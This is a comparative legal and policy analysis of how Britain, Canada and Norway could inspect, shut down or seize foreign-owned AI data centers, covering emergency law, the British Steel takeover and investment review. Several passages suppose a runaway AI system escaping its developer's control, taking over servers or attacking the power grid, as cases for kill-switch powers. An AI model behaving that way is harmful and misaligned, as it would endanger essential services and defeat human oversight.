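### The October clause on AI companies

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled a new clause on AI. The official aim, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to understand how AI-related cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. The details would follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry.

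Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their models and penalize those that refuse. Foreign developers would be covered through "critical supplier" status. Smith wrote that if an energy company or data center used an AI model, both the model and its developer could come within the bill.

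The *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* explains that a regulator would have to designate the supplier, and could do so only if an incident affecting the supplier's own systems could disrupt essential or digital services. The disruption would also have to be likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life in at least part of the country. A model that helps a power company's staff write emails would presumably fail that test, but one that helps balance the electricity grid might pass it.

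Smith also worried that British customers would get new models later. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. Those figures predate the clause, so they can't show its effect, but they suggest that developers sometimes keep a product out of a market with more rules. However, delaying a release is much easier than abandoning a data center.

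Smith's complaint about scrutiny is more convincing. The government added the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments in the Lords, nearly a year after introducing the bill. MPs had another chance to debate the Lords' changes on 24 November, but the power's practical limits would depend largely on regulations that didn't exist yet.

An inspection or a required test is less serious for a cluster's owner than a shutdown, because the chips can usually keep running. The bigger risk may be disclosure, since an inspector examining how a model behaves could need technical information that the company has tried to restrict to a small group of its own staff.

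### Proposals for an emergency shutdown

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the most direct power over data centers. His new clause 12, set out in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems that a data center uses or deploys, in "an AI security or operational emergency." The power would not have existed until ministers made those regulations.

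Supporters wanted the government to be able to act if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Sobel tabled the clause for the Commons debate of 16 June, but the bill went to the Lords without it. In September, Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency shutdown powers in the Lords, including for data centers that threaten national security. He called the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a "runaway system," according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

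Ministers had described a narrower purpose for the bill. In the Lords debate of 14 July, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the minister called the existing regulations "a targeted security intervention" and said the government regulates "only where we must." According to Smith and Telecompaper, the government's own AI clause in October dealt with investigating incidents and testing models. A dedicated shutdown power was still a proposal in December 2026.

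How much a last-resort power would add depends on whose systems are compromised. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and took over the servers it was running on, clause 43 would probably be enough, because that would be unauthorized interference with the operator's systems and a minister could order the operator to turn them off. But if an AI system running on an uncompromised cluster attacked the electricity grid, the compromised systems would be the grid company's. The wording in the September amendments ties a direction to the systems of the company that receives it, so the minister could tell the grid company to defend itself but might have no clear basis for ordering the data center to shut down. A last-resort power would provide that basis.

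It would also give an American owner a new reason to worry, since ministers could stop a cluster that had no security fault and whose operator had broken no rule. Accepting that risk is easiest to justify if turning off the British site would end the emergency. If copies of the same system were running in data centers abroad, a British order might stop only some of them.

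## Britain: emergency seizure and the takeover of British Steel

The British government could already use Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to shut down a data center, even if nobody has hacked it. Part 2 lets the government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including closing a site or taking the building and the chips. No government appears to have ever made such regulations. When ministers wanted control of a Chinese-owned steelworks in April 2025, they asked Parliament for a new law and got it within a day.

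### What the Civil Contingencies Act allows

The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in at least one region of the United Kingdom, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. An event counts as threatening human welfare only if it could cause death, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of health services, transport, communications or the supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The event itself can happen abroad.

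The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice. If that would cause serious delay, the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or a Treasury minister can make them alone. Whoever makes them must be satisfied that an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, that the regulations are necessary to deal with it, and that the need is urgent.

When an existing law could achieve the same result, new regulations are necessary only if relying on that law would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough. Once the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is in force, a minister facing a hacked cluster would probably have to explain why a direction to the operator wasn't enough.

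Emergency regulations can authorize the government to requisition, confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation." They can also ban activities, override other statutes, require people to carry out tasks and allow ministers to deploy troops. At an AI cluster, they could require the operator to stop a training run, require its engineers to keep the cooling system working, or transfer the servers to a government department.

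Every measure must be appropriate and proportionate to the emergency. The regulations can't ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act. Offences they create can carry at most three months in prison, compared with up to five years for breaching an order under the investment screening law.

The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if either House of Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days of receiving them. If Parliament is not sitting, it must return within five days. The government can make new regulations when the old ones lapse, so holding a cluster for six months would take about six sets, each with a vote in both Houses. Anything ministers do before the regulations lapse remains valid, so a completed confiscation could probably outlast them.

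Courts can quash the regulations for breaching human rights, including the right to property, even where the regulations amend an Act of Parliament. So although the regulations can allow seizure "without compensation", the government would risk having them quashed if it took billions of pounds' worth of chips without paying.

The COVID-19 pandemic plainly met the definition of an emergency, but ministers relied on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act instead of Part 2. No court has had to decide how far the powers in Part 2 extend.

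### Which AI events would qualify

| Event | Is it an emergency under the Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system on a British cluster is shutting down parts of the electricity grid | Yes | It disrupts the energy supply |
| A model has helped terrorists make a pathogen | Yes | It threatens lives |
| An American company is about to switch off cloud services that banks and hospitals can't quickly replace | Probably | It could disrupt health services and the supply of money |
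| A foreign state steals model weights | Probably not, on its own | Spying is neither war nor terrorism, and the theft may cause none of the listed harms |
| An AI system in Britain damages only another country's grid | Probably not | The damage must threaten the United Kingdom |
| British companies lose access to the newest models | No | Economic loss is not on the list |
| Ministers want more computing power for research | No | Nothing threatens serious damage |

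Ministers could use emergency regulations to shut down a data center whose AI system was attacking the grid, because these regulations, unlike directions under clause 43 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, don't depend on whose systems an attacker has compromised.

A dangerous model that is still in training is harder to classify. A situation can qualify if it "may cause" loss of life, and those words alone would cover almost any powerful model. The main limits are that the threatened damage must be serious and the need for regulations urgent. If a company planned to publish model weights within days, and testers had found that the model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, ministers would have a good argument for stopping the release. If the model needed another six months of training, ministers would have time to ask Parliament for an ordinary law, and urgency would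 be much harder to show.

With the approval of both Houses, ministers can also extend the list of harms. They could, for example, add the disruption of a named service such as cloud computing. That would make it easier to act when a cluster fails or its owner withdraws it, but a general wish for more computing power still wouldn't count as an emergency.

### Parliament's one-day law

A shortage of steel isn't on the list either, so the Civil Contingencies Act was a poor fit for what happened at British Steel. Jingye, a Chinese industrial group, bought the company out of insolvency in March 2020. British Steel's works at Scunthorpe, in Lincolnshire, have Britain's last two working blast furnaces, which are costly and complicated to restart if they cool.

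The government and British Steel's owner, Jingye, spent more than two years discussing whether to replace the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe with electric furnaces, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026). On 24 March 2025 the government offered £500 million towards the conversion. Jingye refused the next day, saying it was losing £700,000 a day, and British Steel then began consulting its workers on closing the furnaces.

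On 28 March officials advised ministers not to stop the closure. They later told the auditors that they had "no budget or legal power to intervene" at the time. On 31 March they learned that cancelled orders and diverted shipments had left only a few days' supply of raw materials above the minimum level. The government offered to buy more materials but could not reach an agreement with Jingye.

On Friday 11 April ministers announced that they would recall Parliament the next day, according to American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025). Both Houses passed the bill that Saturday, and it took effect immediately. Government officials and advisers from the accounting firm EY were at the works by evening, and Jingye's representatives lost access to the site and the company's accounts. By 22 April British Steel had ensured that both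 furnaces would keep operating.

### Powers over the works

The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* applies when a minister thinks that a steelmaker has stopped or might stop using certain assets in England, and that keeping them in use is in the public interest. The minister can then give written directions to the company and its managers, but only to secure the "continued and safe use" of the assets. A direction can require the company to sign contracts, appoint officers, pay suppliers or stay out of insolvency proceedings.

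If the company disobeys, or the minister sees a risk that it will, the minister can do anything the company could do to keep the assets in use. The minister can enter by force, run the site, block a sale and require help from anyone on the premises or anyone who deals with the company. The state can recover its expenses from the steelmaker or from other companies in its group, so a foreign parent could have to pay for the intervention.

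Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse can bring up to two years in prison, a fine or both. A parent company also commits an offence if it deliberately hinders its subsidiary from complying. The minister can also ask the High Court for an injunction.

The Act allows compensation but doesn't guarantee it. Ministers may set up a scheme for the steelmaker through regulations, and may pay other people who lose money because of a direction. In May 2025 they were preparing the scheme, according to *British Steel* (2025) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The Act has no expiry date. It also creates no special right of appeal, so an owner is left with ordinary judicial review.

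In practice, the government acted mainly by issuing instructions, 17 of them by the end of January 2026. British Steel's own managers continued to run the works under an interim chief executive. EY gave advice but made no management decisions.

### From control to ownership

The National Audit Office put the cost of the intervention at £377 million by the end of January 2026, including £15 million for advisers. It warned that the total could exceed £1.5 billion in 2028 if spending continued at the same rate, excluding any modernization or compensation. By 18 June 2026 the government had provided £555 million for wages, raw materials and other running costs, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026). In September the committee still put the cost at £1.3 million a day. British Steel legally owes the money to the state,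 but the audit office saw no clear prospect of repayment.

None of the instructions changed who owned the shares. The government introduced a bill to change the ownership on 14 May 2026. The *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* became law on 15 July, and by the next day the state owned the company. Jingye had gone 15 months without control of the company while remaining its legal owner.

The minister Blair McDougall apologized to MPs because the regulations that transferred the company had taken effect before Parliament received them. He said the government wanted the acquisition to happen outside working hours, partly because of "commercial and diplomatic sensitivities," according to Westminster Brief's transcript, *British Steel* (2026).

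McDougall also promised to appoint an independent valuer in the autumn and said that compensation "could be nil." According to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*, changes made in the House of Lords require the valuer to consider environmental and safety liabilities. These could reduce any compensation.

Jingye had already begun consultations under an investment treaty before it lost the company, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). In July it called the compensation on offer "virtually zero," according to *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. It repeated its demand for full compensation in August. In September, Parliament's website still listed only two regulations under the 2026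 Act, both dealing with the transfer. Whether international law entitles Jingye to more than the valuer awards is a separate dispute.

### Could Parliament do this to an AI cluster?

On 28 March 2025 officials saw no legal power to intervene at the Scunthorpe steelworks, but fifteen days later they were inside the works with the power to run them. A list of existing statutes therefore understates what a British government can do to a foreign-owned site, because the government can gain new powers within weeks.

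The 2025 Act would also be easy to adapt for data centers. It has only ten sections, and little in them is specific to steel apart from the definition of a steelmaker. British courts can declare an Act incompatible with human rights but can't strike it down, so they would give an owner less protection against a new Act than against emergency regulations.

The speed of the vote is a little misleading, because officials had studied ways to intervene, including new legislation, in October 2024, and Jingye had been warning of closure since July of that year. Parliament is much slower without an immediate deadline. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, was still before Parliament in late November 2026. According to American Legal Blogger, Parliament had last extended ministers' powers to intervene in a particular industry in this way in 2008, when it let the government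 nationalize the bank Northern Rock.

The threatened closure probably mattered most, because letting the furnaces cool would have been hard to reverse and MPs had to decide within days. An AI cluster can usually be switched back on, so an emergency Saturday sitting would be harder to justify. The closest parallel would be an American company preparing to withdraw computing services that British hospitals and banks couldn't replace in time. A training run about to produce a dangerous model would also create a deadline, but the steel law's powers exist to keep equipment in use, so a law modelled on it would need a different purpose.

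It's harder to say how much Jingye's nationality mattered. McDougall told MPs that the previous owners' "national identity" was not why the government had acted. Some evidence supports this. Officials concluded in October 2023 that the national security case for keeping the furnaces was "not substantiated," and Northern Rock was a British bank. But British ministers would surely hesitate longer before seizing an American company's property, because Britain depends on the United States for defence, intelligence, advanced chips and much of its cloud software. The Dutch government's 2025 order over the chipmaker Nexperia also involved a Chinese owner, so it doesn't show how a European government would treat an American one.

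Jingye also reportedly paid only £50 million to £70 million for British Steel, which had made losses since 2021, so a minister could suggest that the company might be worth nothing. It would be hard to say the same about a profitable data center full of new chips. The government would face a much larger compensation claim, and the seizure could deter other foreign companies from investing while Britain was trying to attract the money for 6 gigawatts of AI capacity.

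The biggest practical difference between a steelworks and an AI data center is who can run the site. British Steel had about 4,000 permanent employees, and the state could buy iron ore and coal from other suppliers. Even so, production fell behind target almost every week, partly because the equipment was old. An AI cluster needs far fewer people on site, but some of its most important staff may administer the software and control access to the models from the United States.

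A copy of the steel law wouldn't solve this problem, because it would only let a minister do what the British company could do. If that company didn't hold the keys to the encrypted model weights, the minister wouldn't get them either. Parliament could order the American parent to hand over the keys and make refusal a crime. Britain could collect fines from the group's British assets, but it would have trouble forcing engineers in California to cooperate. Without the keys, the state would have a building, a power supply and perhaps usable chips. If the chips were usable, it could run a model whose weights anyone can download.

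Passing a law aimed at one company would also give its owner time to react. Jingye couldn't move its blast furnaces between the Friday announcement and the Saturday vote, but an AI company could use that day to copy its weights abroad, wipe the servers and lock the chips. Ministers could avoid giving a warning by using emergency regulations, or by passing a general law first and applying it to a particular company later, outside working hours. The warning would matter much less if they only wanted to stop the cluster, because they could have the electricity supplier cut the power.

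## Canada: investment review and the Emergencies Act

Unlike Britain, Canada can review a foreign company's decision to build a data center, not just the purchases involved. The power comes from the *Investment Canada Act* (1985). In November 2024 the cabinet used the Act to order TikTok's Canadian subsidiary to close, although nobody was selling the company.

### Which investments the government can review

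Part IV.1 of the Investment Canada Act covers national security. It applies when a non-Canadian establishes a new Canadian business, takes control of an existing one, or establishes or acquires any part of an entity that operates in Canada and has any place of operations, workers or assets there. There is no minimum value, according to *Investment Canada Act*, a guide for foreign investors by the law firm Davies. A 5 percent stake in a data center operator could therefore lead to a review.

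Unlike the British law, the Act doesn't cover domestic buyers. But the minister can treat a nominally Canadian company as foreign if foreigners control it in practice.

The law is less clear about expansions. A "new Canadian business" generally has to be unrelated to anything the investor already does in Canada, so a second data center for an existing cloud company may not count. The government could still review the project if the company created a new subsidiary for it or bought part of another entity. If the existing subsidiary built the data center on its own land, Part IV.1 probably wouldn't apply.

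### From first notice to cabinet order

The Minister of Industry runs the review. If the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that an investment could injure national security, the minister can notify the investor that a full review may follow. An investor who has not completed the deal must then wait to complete it. The minister orders the full review after consulting the Minister of Public Safety.

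The minister must impose interim conditions if they are necessary to prevent harm during the review. Mondaq's *Investing in Canada*, a lawyers' briefing, gives as examples an order to keep the business separate from its new owner and a limit on the owner's access to sensitive data. Such an order could keep the new owner's engineers away from an AI cluster's servers for months.

The minister can end the review after finding that the investment would do no harm. The minister can also accept undertakings, which are binding written promises from the investor, if the Minister of Public Safety agrees that they remove the risk. Otherwise the case goes to cabinet, including when the minister can't tell whether the investment would be harmful.

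Cabinet can take "any measures" it considers advisable to protect national security, including blocking the investment, attaching conditions and forcing the investor to sell. The Act sets no time limit on these orders.

A full review can take 200 days, and the average in 2024–25 was 102 days, according to *Foreign Direct Investment*, a handout from the law firm BLG. If the investor has filed a notice, the government has 45 days to start the process, according to Mondaq's *Canada updates national security review guidelines amid trade tensions* (2025). If the investment doesn't require a filing and the investor hasn't volunteered one, it has five years. An American company that notified the government of its new Canadian business and heard nothing for 45 days is therefore fairly safe from Part IV.1 until it makes another investment.

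Part IV.1 provides no compensation, and the only way to challenge a decision is judicial review in the Federal Court. The daily penalties are in the tens of thousands of dollars unless regulations set a higher figure, far below Britain's maximum of 5 percent of worldwide turnover. The stronger sanction is losing the property. If an owner outside Canada ignores a court order to sell, the court can transfer the shares or assets to a trustee, who sells them and pays the owner what is left after fees. The owner could therefore receive only a forced-sale price.

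### The 2024 amendments

Parliament amended the Act in 2024, but only some of the changes have taken effect.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| The minister can extend reviews and impose interim conditions | In force since 3 September 2024 |
| The minister can end a review by accepting undertakings | In force since 3 September 2024 |
| Investors in listed sectors must file before closing certain deals | Passed, not in force |
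| Failing to make a required filing brings a penalty of at least C$500,000 | Passed, not in force |
| The government can review any purchase of a Canadian business's assets by a foreign state-owned enterprise | Passed, not in force |

For now, investors can usually file up to 30 days after closing. In October 2026, the lawyers Chris Hersh and Joshua Hollenberg expected the requirement to file earlier to start in early 2027 (*New critical path for critical minerals deals*, Canadian Mining Journal, 2026). The government still had to name the sectors it would cover. Davies expects them to match the activities that the national security guidelines already highlight.

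The new rule will cover some minority stakes. An investor will have to file if the target works in a listed sector and the investor could gain both access to important assets or unpublished technical information and a special right, such as the right to appoint a director. An American fund that takes 10 percent of a Canadian data center company and a board seat could meet that test. A company that establishes a new Canadian business will not have to file before starting, but the government can still review the investment.

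### How American owners fare

In March 2025, just after the United States imposed broad tariffs on Canada, the industry minister added a factor to the national security guidelines, according to Mondaq's *Regulatory elbows up* (2025). The government may now consider whether an investment would undermine Canada's economic security by integrating a Canadian business more closely with a foreign economy. An American purchase of a large Canadian data center company could easily do that, since the buyer might run the company as part of a continental network and reserve its chips for American customers.

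There is little sign so far that the government has used the factor against Americans. The industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, lists the final decisions it has announced since November 2022. They concern TikTok, the camera maker Hikvision, two small technology companies called Bluvec and Pegauni, and three investors in lithium and other critical minerals. No American company is on the list. But the minister doesn't have to announce decisions, so an American investor could have accepted conditions without the public knowing.

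Undertakings are common. Six of the 16 investments that went through extended reviews in 2024–25 ended with undertakings, according to Mondaq's *Canada and China reinvigorate cross-border investment*. BLG gives 30 extended reviews for the same year, so the two may be counting different stages. For an American data center, the government might ask for Canadian control of sensitive data or a guaranteed share of the computing power.

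### The order to close TikTok Canada

On 6 November 2024 cabinet ordered the wind-up of TikTok Technology Canada. The government didn't publicly explain the security concern in detail, but its announcement referred to a policy on foreign states using digital media to spread or manipulate information.

The order applied to the company and its offices. Canadians could keep using the app, which TikTok says has more than 14 million monthly users in the country (Free Malaysia Today, *Court rules TikTok can continue to operate in Canada for now*, 2026).

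TikTok challenged the shutdown order in Federal Court, but the court never ruled on the merits. On 19 January 2026 the government told the court that both sides had agreed to ask it to cancel the order, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Federal government asked court to set aside Ottawa’s shutdown order for TikTok* (2026). Justice Russel Zinn did so two days later, without giving reasons, and sent the case back to the minister, Mélanie Joly. On 9 March Joly let the company stay in return for new binding undertakings, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Joly’s statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (2026).

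The order had stood for more than 14 months, and TikTok's offices were still open when it ended. Davies' lawyers think the reversal may mean the government would now rather accept commitments than order closures. One case is weak evidence for that, and they also note that a June 2025 order closing Hikvision's Canadian business appears to remain in effect.

The case also left open whether the Act lets cabinet dissolve a company. The Act's examples of what cabinet can do don't include this, so the order relied on the general words "any measures." A data center owner could still argue that those words don't authorize dissolution.

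TikTok could serve Canadians without its Canadian offices, but a data center needs its building, power and a local operator. An order to wind up the operating company would probably stop the cluster unless another company took it over. Customers might still be able to use the same AI model if it were run from a site in the United States. The order wouldn't give the Canadian government the right to use the chips.

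### The four kinds of emergency

Investment review doesn't help a government that needs to act against a long-established owner. The main federal law for that is the Emergencies Act of 1988, which applies regardless of who owns the property. It lets cabinet declare four kinds of emergency, each with its own powers.

| Kind | Cause | First period | Main powers over property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | Natural disaster, disease, accident or pollution | 90 days | Requisition, use or dispose of property; control the distribution of essential goods and services |
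| Public order | Threats to the security of Canada | 30 days | Take control of public utilities and services; ban the use of specified property |
| International | Intimidation, coercion or serious force involving another country | 60 days | Control an industry and its equipment; appropriate property or services |
| War | War or armed conflict involving Canada or an ally | 120 days | Almost anything cabinet reasonably believes is necessary, except conscription |

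The situation must also be a national emergency, meaning it is urgent, critical and temporary. It must either seriously endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety on a scale that a province can't handle, or seriously threaten the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. Cabinet can't use the Act if another Canadian law would deal with the problem effectively.

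A declaration takes effect immediately. Within seven sitting days, the government must ask both Houses of Parliament to confirm it, and a vote against it in either House ends the emergency. Cabinet can extend an emergency, but Parliament must confirm the extension too.

The government must pay reasonable compensation to people who suffer loss because of emergency measures. This duty matters more than it would in Britain, because Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms doesn't contain a general right to property. An investment treaty might entitle an American owner to more.

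American owners have most reason to worry about an international emergency. Suppose Washington told American cloud companies to cut off Canadian customers during a trade dispute, and hospital systems began to fail. Cabinet could call this coercion by another country. If it could also show that lives or national security were at serious risk and that no other law was adequate, it could take control of the companies' equipment in Canada or appropriate a cluster. Cabinet would have a much weaker case if the dispute involved only tariffs.

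A runaway AI system fits the categories less well. If a system on a Canadian cluster were damaging the electricity grid, cabinet might treat it as an accident and use the public welfare powers. Cabinet would need a "threat to the security of Canada" to use the public order powers. The law defines such threats mainly as espionage, sabotage, foreign interference and politically motivated violence, and a malfunctioning AI system has no political motive. A model in training that had harmed nobody would probably fall outside all four categories unless an accident was imminent.

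### What the courts decided about 2022

The government first used the Act on 14 February 2022, when it declared a public order emergency over the "Freedom Convoy" protests against pandemic rules. It banned some public assemblies and required banks to freeze the accounts of certain people. It ended the emergency after nine days.

In January 2024 the Federal Court found the declaration unreasonable and beyond the government's powers. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed on 16 January 2026. According to its summary of the judgment, it also found that the measures had infringed freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable search and seizure.

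The case depended largely on what counts as a threat to the security of Canada. The relevant part of the definition requires serious violence against people or property. The economic damage from the border blockades was significant but didn't meet that requirement, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association, et al*.

This was a strict reading for emergency law. Courts in common law countries have usually deferred to governments on whether an emergency exists, according to the Administrative Law Matters commentary *Not Such an Emergency* (2026). If the ruling stands, a Canadian cabinet couldn't declare a public order emergency just because losing a cluster would be expensive. The ruling bears less on an international emergency, which has a different definition that no government has yet relied on.

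The government has appealed, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the case, so the strict reading could still change. The court hadn't set a hearing date by the end of that month, and some written arguments aren't due until May 2027.

Even a strict court may be too slow to protect a training run. The 2022 measures lasted nine days, but the first judgment on whether they were lawful came almost two years later. An American company whose cluster had stood idle for a month could win in court and be compensated, but by then a competitor might have released a better model. The judgment helps owners mainly by giving the next cabinet a reason to hesitate before using similar measures.

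### Bill C-8 and secret directions

Canada has no direct equivalent of Britain's planned rules for data centers. The closest law is Bill C-8, which received royal assent on 15 June 2026. It amends the Telecommunications Act and creates a Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act for operators in finance, telecommunications, energy and transportation (Government of Canada, 2026).

BLG's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2025), updated after the bill passed, explains that the law's provisions will take effect gradually, on dates that cabinet chooses. As of December 2026, the law is best treated as passed but not fully in force.

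Data centers aren't one of the four sectors, so an AI cluster isn't covered just because it is large. A phone company's data center could be covered if the phone network depends on it. An American cloud company could also be affected through a customer, for instance if the government ordered a bank to change how it protects systems that run in the cloud company's data center. The bill as introduced in 2025 also let cabinet add other vital services under federal jurisdiction, which might later include cloud computing.

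That version let cabinet direct a designated operator to take any measure to protect a critical computer system. The operator could disclose the direction, or its existence, only as far as necessary to comply. An American parent company might therefore struggle to find out what its Canadian supplier had been directed to do.

The telecommunications part of the bill may matter more to a cluster. As introduced, it let the minister order a telecoms company to stop serving a particular customer if this was necessary to secure the telecommunications system. It also ruled out compensation for losses this caused. A data center that lost its outside connections could finish some of the work already on its chips, but users couldn't reach it and engineers in the United States couldn't manage it. MPs substantively amended the bill before passing it, so the final powers may be narrower.

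### Electricity, defence supplies and the American sites

Ottawa has less control over a data center's electricity than London does, because the provinces run most of the power system. An American company in Quebec or Alberta depends mainly on provincial decisions for its grid connection. The federal Energy Supplies Emergency Act mainly covers oil shortages, so it is poorly suited to redirecting electricity from a data center to homes. In a public welfare emergency under the Emergencies Act, however, cabinet could regulate the distribution of electricity as an essential service.

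The Defence Production Act mainly sets out how the federal government buys defence supplies, so it doesn't look like an easy way to commandeer chips either. The government could probably use it to buy computing power for the military, but forcing a company to hand over a cluster would be much easier to justify under the Emergencies Act.

Buying capacity may be the more realistic way to secure access. Amazon and Microsoft run large cloud data centers in Canada, but the government's published security decisions impose no conditions on them. In December 2024 the federal government promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Canadian AI company, to help it buy computing power at a new Canadian data center run by the American company CoreWeave. A government that pays for computing power can negotiate guaranteed access before it commits the money, when the American owner has a reason to agree.

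## Norway: the Security Act, requisition law and data center rules

Under the Security Act of 2018, Norway's cabinet can order a company to stop an activity that threatens national security, even if the activity is legal, no sale is involved and there is no emergency. Britain and Canada have no standing power that broad. The Act also lets the government review purchases of sensitive companies. Older laws let the state take property in wartime, and data centers have had their own security rules since 2025.

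These laws all bear on an AI data center near Narvik, a port above the Arctic Circle. Its developers announced it in July 2025 as Stargate Norway, a project for OpenAI, but its owner and main customer have since changed.

### Who controls the Narvik data center

The original partners were OpenAI, the Norwegian investment company Aker, and Nscale, a London-based company that builds data centers and rents out AI chips. A merger filing to Norway's competition authority, Konkurransetilsynet (2025), lists an Aker subsidiary as owning, through companies it controlled, the site at Kvandal outside Narvik and several others in the region.

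Aker then gave up its direct ownership in two steps. In September 2025 it agreed to put part of its Narvik land into a joint venture with Nscale, according to Aker (2025), and became a 9.3 percent shareholder in Nscale. In March 2026 it transferred its half of the joint venture to Nscale and invested another $350 million in cash, raising its stake in Nscale to about 23.9 percent, counting shares that Nscale may still have to issue, according to a notice to the Oslo stock exchange (Aker 2026).

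OpenAI never signed a contract for the site. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026), Microsoft agreed in April to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips there, on top of an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion. OpenAI still expects to use computing power in Norway, but through Microsoft, as a spokesperson explained in ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*

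| Part of the project | Who holds it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Site | Nscale, through the former joint venture |
| Chips | Probably Nscale |
| Computing capacity | Microsoft, as a customer |
| Running the facility | Nordscale Operations, owned 51% by Nscale's Norwegian company and 49% by Nordkraft |
| Regional power grid | Nordkraft, owned by local municipalities and a Swedish energy company |

The owner state is therefore Britain, not the United States. Nscale's parent is an English company, although it applied in September 2026 to list its shares in New York (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*). The US government can give orders to Microsoft, but Microsoft has only a customer's rights at Narvik. If Norway closed the site, Nscale would lose the use of its property and Microsoft would lose the computing power it had rented.

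The site is also smaller so far than the announcements suggest. The partners planned 230 megawatts and wanted 100,000 Nvidia chips there by the end of 2026, according to Nscale. Satellite images from July 2026 showed no building in operation, according to *Microsoft Narvik Norway* by the research group Epoch AI, which projected that two buildings with 92 megawatts of computing equipment would be running by the end of the year. That may be optimistic, since the builder, which has contracts for three buildings with a combined 100 megawatts, plans to finish in 2027, according to *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026).

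Sources also disagree about the final size. Nscale hoped to add 290 megawatts to the first 230, for a total of 520. But Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026) reports that the site has 230 megawatts of grid capacity and could expand to a total of 290. The lower total is safer to use because grid capacity limits how many chips the site can run.

### How a company comes under the Security Act

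The Security Act automatically covers public bodies and suppliers on classified contracts. It covers other companies only if a ministry decides to include them. As passed by Norway's parliament (Stortinget, *Lovvedtak 27*, 2018), the Act requires the ministry to include a company if it handles classified information, or if its systems, infrastructure or activities are of decisive importance to a "fundamental national function." Such a function is a service whose loss would affect the state's ability to protect national security.

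Parliament widened the test with changes that took effect on 1 July 2023. A ministry can now bring a company under the Act if the company is decisive for national security interests, without linking it to a particular national function. It can also apply the ownership rules alone to a company whose importance is "substantial" but not decisive, according to Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 116* (2023).

The ministry must warn a company before including it. If the ministry decides not to include a company that the National Security Authority (NSM) has recommended, NSM can take the question to whichever ministry has overall responsibility for civilian or military security.

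The case for bringing the Narvik data center under the Act would be much stronger if Norwegian hospitals, banks or the armed forces came to depend on it. Its size alone wouldn't be enough, because if it mostly served Microsoft's customers in other countries, Norway could lose it without losing any fundamental function. The government can also change its decision as the customers change, so an owner who starts outside the Act could later be brought under it.

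A company subject to the full Act must assess its risks, hold security exercises and report incidents immediately. Inspectors can demand access to its systems and order it to take security measures. The cost of those measures must be reasonable for the benefit, and the company can appeal the order. These orders resemble the directions in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but they don't require a specific threat.

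A company covered by the Act must also tell the authorities if it learns that someone is planning or carrying out an activity that may put national security at risk, even if it would otherwise owe someone confidentiality. If the Act covered Nordkraft, for example, the company might have to report its own business partner.

### The ownership review

The rules in force since 2019 require notice from anyone, Norwegian or foreign, who acquires at least a third of a company subject to the Security Act or otherwise gains significant influence over it. The responsible ministry can approve the purchase or send the case to cabinet. Under section 10-3, cabinet can stop the purchase or set conditions if there is a "not insignificant" risk to national security interests, according to guidance from NSM.

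The 2023 amendments would make the review much stricter:

- A buyer would have to give notice on reaching 10 percent, and again at 20 percent, one third, 50 percent, two thirds and 90 percent.
- Nobody could complete a notifiable purchase before the review ended.
- The parties could not share information useful for threatening national security before completion, unless the government consented.
- NSM could fine a buyer who failed to give notice, even through carelessness.

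These parts have passed but are probably not yet in force. The Ministry of Justice and Public Security's English translation of the *Act relating to national security (Security Act)* (2018) has an undated table of amendments that lists the new notice rules as awaiting a start date. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) said they were expected to take effect during 2026, but *Update on coming changes to Norwegian FDI rules and regimes*, a briefing from before the spring by the law firm BAHR, described the timing as uncertain.

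The 10 percent rule would matter to Nscale because it covers indirect purchases. If a ministry had put Nscale's Norwegian company under the Act, an investor who bought a tenth of the English parent's shares in New York would normally gain an indirect tenth of the Norwegian company and have to notify the Norwegian authorities. Aker wouldn't need to give notice of the stake it already has, but would if that stake later reached a third.

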